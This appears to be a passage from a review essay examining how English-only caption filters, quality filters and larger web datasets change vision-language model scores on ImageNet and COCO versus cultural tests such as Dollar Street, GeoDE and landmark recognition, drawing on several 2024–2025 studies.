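Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, tested the effect of this filter. They trained some models on only WebLI's English pairs, some on all pairs in their original languages, and some on all pairs with the captions machine-translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion pairs during training. They trained three models on each kind of data, which helps separate real differences from chance variation between runs.

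| Test | English only | Worldwide, original languages | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO, find the caption | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| COCO, find the picture | 42.9% | 38.1% | 37.8% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Concepts from MaRVL | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |

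A developer would keep the English filter after looking only at ImageNet and COCO, but drop it after looking at the other four tests. All the differences between the English-only and translated versions are statistically significant. In one example, the English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto.

Richards and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones and found that scores on ImageNet and on global collections rise together. Pouget and colleagues compared more than 40 models with the same design and amount of training, and found that models scoring higher on one kind of test typically scored lower on the other. Only about a third of WebLI's image-text pairs are in English, so a model trained on the worldwide pairs sees far fewer original English captions than one trained for the same amount on English pairs alone.

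Apart from landmarks, the gains are small. Translated worldwide data added 1.4 points on Dollar Street, 1.0 on GeoDE and 1.7 on MaRVL's concepts, but lowered scores by more than 5 points on each COCO test. Without translation, the gains on Dollar Street and GeoDE were only 0.3 and 0.2 points, within the noise. The pictures are the same either way, and the names in these tests are in English, so much of the measured gain depends on linking the pictures to English words.

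Another of the study's tests is more relevant to VQA models, which use only the picture network. Without changing the trained networks, Pouget and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the lists of numbers they produce, using up to 25 example pictures per country, to predict where a photograph was taken. On GeoDE, accuracy was 23.2% with the English-only network, 37.1% with the untranslated worldwide one and 36.5% with the translated one. The picture network had therefore learned much more about how different countries look from worldwide data, with or without translation.

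A multilingual test would not have alerted the developer either. On XM3600, which has 100 pictures for each of 36 languages, the three kinds of model did about equally well with English captions and with local captions translated into English. Pouget and colleagues looked through the pictures and concluded that tourists probably took most of those from non-Western countries. Cars appear in 12% of the pictures from the Arab world. *MaXM* adapts XM3600 for question answering, so its pictures may also be unrepresentative of the countries where they were taken. This weakens *MaXM*'s evidence that a picture's location alone hardly lowers scores.

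### Low-income homes and a partial remedy

The English filter lowered accuracy most on pictures from the poorest households. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of the Dollar Street pictures from homes with incomes up to $200 a month, and 62.4% of those from homes above about $2,000, a gap of 32.5 points. Dropping the filter and training on translated worldwide data reduced the gap by about a sixth, to 27.4 points. The rest must have other causes, such as Dollar Street's labels, dark rooms or a shortage of pictures of poor homes on the web in any language.

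Pouget and colleagues recommend training on worldwide data first and on English captions for a short time at the end, or mixing the two from the start. These are some of the results:

| Training | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Worldwide only, translated | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Five-sixths worldwide, then one-sixth English | 45.9% | 70.3% |
| Mixed throughout, five parts worldwide to one part English | 49.7% | 68.9% |
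| Mixed throughout, one part worldwide to five parts English | 46.4% | 70.3% |

Ending training with English captions restores the ImageNet score but keeps only about 2 of the 6 points gained on landmarks. The paper describes this as improving cultural understanding without sacrificing performance on the popular tests, which is true of ImageNet, but most of the landmark gain is lost. Mixing in a small share of worldwide data did slightly better than the final English stage at the same ImageNet score. However, a developer who already has a worldwide model can add the final stage with less than a twelfth of the computing needed to train a new model.

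When trained in the reverse order, with English data first and worldwide data for the last sixth of training, the model scored 46.2% on landmarks but only 68.5% on ImageNet. Developers who start from an English-only model therefore can't get the same compromise by adding worldwide data afterwards.

### Ten times as much data

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested whether a much larger collection would still improve models. They gathered 100 billion image-text pairs from the web without filtering by language or quality, and drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion. Every model was trained on 100 billion examples in total, so each pair was used about ten times with the 10-billion sample and once with the full collection.

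On 15 tests that the paper calls Western-centric, including ImageNet and COCO retrieval, moving from 10 to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference. Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the gains outweigh the losses, gave a p-value of 0.9, so random variation could easily produce changes like these. On six tests of cultural diversity, the difference was significant, with a p-value of 0.002. For the middle-sized model, accuracy at naming the country of a Dollar Street photograph rose from 35.9% to 41.7%.

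Six tests of one model couldn't produce a p-value as low as 0.002, so the figure must combine all 18 comparisons across the three model sizes. Scores improved in 16 of them. But all 18 use the same three image collections, which makes them less independent than the Wilcoxon test assumes, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 0.002 suggests.

The six cultural tests also measure two different skills. Three ask the model to recognise objects or landmarks, and three ask where a photograph was taken. Averages calculated from the published error rates separate them:

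| Model size | Gain on 15 Western-centred tests | Gain on recognising objects and landmarks | Gain on placing photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.0 points | 0.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Middle | 0.7 points | 0.2 points | 5.2 points |
| Large | 0.1 points | 0.9 points | 3.7 points |

Nearly all the gain on the cultural tests came from identifying where photographs were taken. Recognition of objects and landmarks improved by less than a point, about as little as scores on the Western-centred tests.

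The larger collection also didn't help poorer homes much. The income gap on Dollar Street narrowed by about 1 point for the small and large models and widened slightly for the middle one. Wang and colleagues report that such disparities shrank overall, but the improvement is clearer on GeoDE, where the gap between regions narrowed for all three models, by 0.3 to 1.2 points.

Rare material probably benefits from the larger collection because a model needs many different examples of it. Telugu, which has tens of millions of speakers in India, accounts for 0.036% of the pairs, or 3.6 million in the 10-billion sample and 36 million in the full collection. The large model's accuracy at finding the Telugu caption for a picture rose from 26.9% to 34.7%, while its accuracy for the English captions of the same pictures rose by less than 2 points.

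### Progress that a narrow test misses

Wang and colleagues' results show how narrow tests can understate progress, although critics usually argue that they overstate it. A developer who paid to gather ten times as much data and tested the model only on ImageNet and COCO would see almost no improvement and might go back to the smaller collection, even though the larger one would have made the model better at finding captions in Telugu and at telling countries apart.

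The Western-centred tests that Wang and colleagues describe as saturated are not saturated in Akhtar and colleagues' sense. The large model scored 75.1% on ImageNet, and the best SigLIP 2 model later reached 85.0%, so a much higher score was possible. The extra data taught the model little that ImageNet tests. A test can therefore fail to measure progress long before its scores reach a ceiling, and this failure is harder to notice because the scores still rise with other improvements.

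Low starting scores could be another explanation, since a model that places 36% of photographs correctly has more room to improve than one with a near-perfect score. Wang and colleagues checked this on XM3600, where scores differ widely between languages, and found only a weak link between a language's score and its gain. This makes the explanation less likely, but the check didn't include the Dollar Street or GeoDE tests.

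How much progress ImageNet and COCO missed here depends on which skills an assistant should have. They missed very little progress in recognising soap, stoves and landmarks around the world, but they missed a substantial gain in noticing that a street is in Dhaka and answering accordingly.

### Filters for quality

Developers often remove pairs whose caption seems to fit the picture badly. Wang and colleagues tested this with two filters, each of which kept 5 billion pairs. One used CLIP, and the other used a model that they had trained on unfiltered web data. For comparison, they drew a random sample of 5 billion English pairs. The table shows scores after 30 billion examples of training:

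| Test | Random English pairs | CLIP filter | Other filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7% | 76.1% | 73.6% |
| COCO, find the caption | 63.0% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Landmarks | 55.8% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| Dollar Street, name the object | 50.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Dollar Street, name the country | 27.5% | 17.2% | 12.2% |

The CLIP filter lowered accuracy at naming the country of a Dollar Street photograph by 10 points, but accuracy at recognising the objects by only 2. Anyone who tested only on ImageNet and COCO would miss these losses and see a clear improvement. A likely reason for the losses is that CLIP was trained on English captions and gives low scores to image-text pairs about things its training data covered poorly.

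That can't be the whole explanation, because the other filter reduced performance on landmarks and countries even more. It also produced the best score on Dollar Street's objects, which contradicts the paper's statement that all filtered datasets do worse outside the Western-centred tests. Perhaps it tends to keep captions that describe the picture, such as "a bar of soap", and discard those that give a proper name. Looking at the discarded captions would settle this.

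Worldwide data also keeps its advantage after filtering. Pouget and colleagues repeated their comparison after discarding about 60% of the pairs for poor quality. Translated worldwide data still did better on landmarks and Dollar Street, by a little over 2 points each, and still did worse on COCO. Its disadvantage on ImageNet shrank to 0.6 points.

In at least one case, the standard tests shaped the training data directly. DFN's developers chose training pairs for the model, another of this kind, with a filter they had tuned on ImageNet, COCO and Flickr, a set of captioned photographs. Tschannen and colleagues note this when comparing DFN with SigLIP 2. At about the same size, DFN scores 82.2% on ImageNet and SigLIP 2 scores 82.5%. DFN leads by 5 points at finding COCO pictures from their captions but trails by 8 points on ObjectNet, one of the robustness tests. The two models differ in many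 other ways, and ObjectNet isn't a cultural test, but the results are what one would expect if a filter tuned to certain tests mainly raised scores on those tests.

### From captions to questions

Pouget and colleagues tested no models that produce answers, and name this as a limitation. Wang and colleagues did take that step with PaliGemma, a Google vision-language model. They used their middle-sized picture networks as its visual part, trained the combination on 50 million examples, then fine-tuned it for each task. These are the results with the picture network kept fixed in the first stage:

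| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| GQA | 63.4 | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| OK-VQA | 60.4 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
| VizWiz | 72.3 | 71.2 | 72.8 |
| xGQA | 55.2 | 55.2 | 55.0 |
| MaRVL | 76.7 | 76.2 | 76.6 |

The amount of web data made no consistent difference to scores. Many fell slightly from 1 to 10 billion pairs and recovered at 100 billion, which looks like noise. A developer guided by VQAv2 would have had no reason to gather more than 1 billion pairs.

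MaRVL is the only test in the table with pictures chosen for cultural range, and it showed no benefit either. But its statements mostly require counting and comparing, and fine-tuning on each task may hide differences between the networks. The tasks didn't include CVQA or CulturalVQA, where information about the country could help a model name a dish or a festival. GIMMICK suggests it would, since telling GPT-4o the country raised its scores in every region.

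Nobody appears to have built two VQA models that differ only in whether their image encoder learned from English or worldwide captions, and compared them on both VQAv2 and a cultural test. Whether the effects of caption choice carry over to question answering is therefore unproven for either kind of test. Filtering for English captions raises scores on ImageNet and COCO retrieval, but there is no evidence that it does so on VQAv2, which may be insensitive to the choice.

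Dropping the English filter changed object recognition by 1 to 2 points and landmark recognition by about 6. InternVL's scores on the American and Ethiopian questions in CulturalVQA were 45 points apart, so even if the whole effect of the filter carried over to VQA, it would explain only a small part of the largest gaps.

### What developers changed in 2025

At least one developer has acted on this research. For SigLIP 2, released in February 2025, Tschannen and colleagues took 90% of the training pairs from English web pages and 10% from pages in other languages, following a recommendation they cite from Pouget and colleagues. They say they wanted a good balance between English and multilingual test scores. They therefore still used benchmarks to guide their choice of data, but considered more kinds of benchmark.

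The change was modest, since English accounts for only about 35% of the unfiltered pairs that Wang and colleagues collected. SigLIP 2 scored 55.2% on Dollar Street, compared with 52.1% for a SigLIP model of the same size, and 44.4% at placing GeoDE photographs in the right region, compared with 36.2%. It also used several new training methods, so these gains can't be credited to the data alone.

Meta went further by training a model on captions in more than 300 languages, with no language filter and no machine translation. In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that developers had kept the filter partly because no public method existed for selecting good captions in other languages, a practical reason unrelated to narrow tests. But they also cite the lower English scores of multilingual models, which developers usually measure on ImageNet.

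Their method starts with a list of concepts for each language, taken from Wikipedia and a multilingual dictionary. It keeps captions that mention a listed concept, but discards some of those about common concepts, such as cats, so that they don't crowd out rarer ones, such as landmarks. If the threshold is 170,000 matches, a caption whose only listed concept has 1.7 million matches has a one-in-ten chance of being kept. Captions that mention a concept below the threshold are always kept. Each language has its own threshold, set so that concepts below it account for 6% of the matches, as in English.

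The project's web page, Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025), compares versions of the largest model:

| Training captions | Pairs seen | ImageNet | Landmarks | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 13 billion | 80.4% | 52.8% | 37.2% | 93.4% |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5% | 65.8% | 37.2% | 94.3% |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3% | 69.0% | 37.9% | 93.4% |
| All except English | 17 billion | 71.4% | 68.6% | 35.7% | 91.7% |

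With equal training, worldwide captions raised the landmark score by 13 points but lowered the ImageNet score by about 1. This conflict between the two kinds of test disappeared only when the model processed 2.3 times as many image-caption pairs during training. Chuang and colleagues chose that number so that the model would process as many English pairs as before, in addition to the pairs in other languages. The comparison shows that the added captions do not harm English performance in a large model, but using the same extra computing on English pairs might also have raised the ImageNet score.

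The next smaller model lost 0.7 points on ImageNet even with the longer training, and a much smaller one lost 2.8 points in early experiments. A developer who tests new data on small models and judges them by ImageNet would therefore still keep the English filter.

Scores on household objects barely improved, as in the DeepMind studies. The Dollar Street score rose by 0.7 points, the GeoDE score didn't change, and the model trained without English captions did worse on both than the English-only one. Worldwide captions clearly teach a model the names of places, but there is much less evidence that they teach it to recognise ordinary things in homes around the world.

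Meta FAIR also reports results on CVQA, apparently the only cultural VQA test in these four projects. Meta CLIP 2 scored 61.5% in English and 57.4% in the local languages, compared with 58.5% and 49.0% for SigLIP 2. Meta CLIP 2 only matches pictures with text, yet it did better in English than LLaVA-1.5, which has a full language model and scored 48.9%. The results table does not include a CVQA score for the English-only version, although that version could have attempted the English questions. That score would have been a first direct measure of how much the English filter lowers accuracy on questions about local life.
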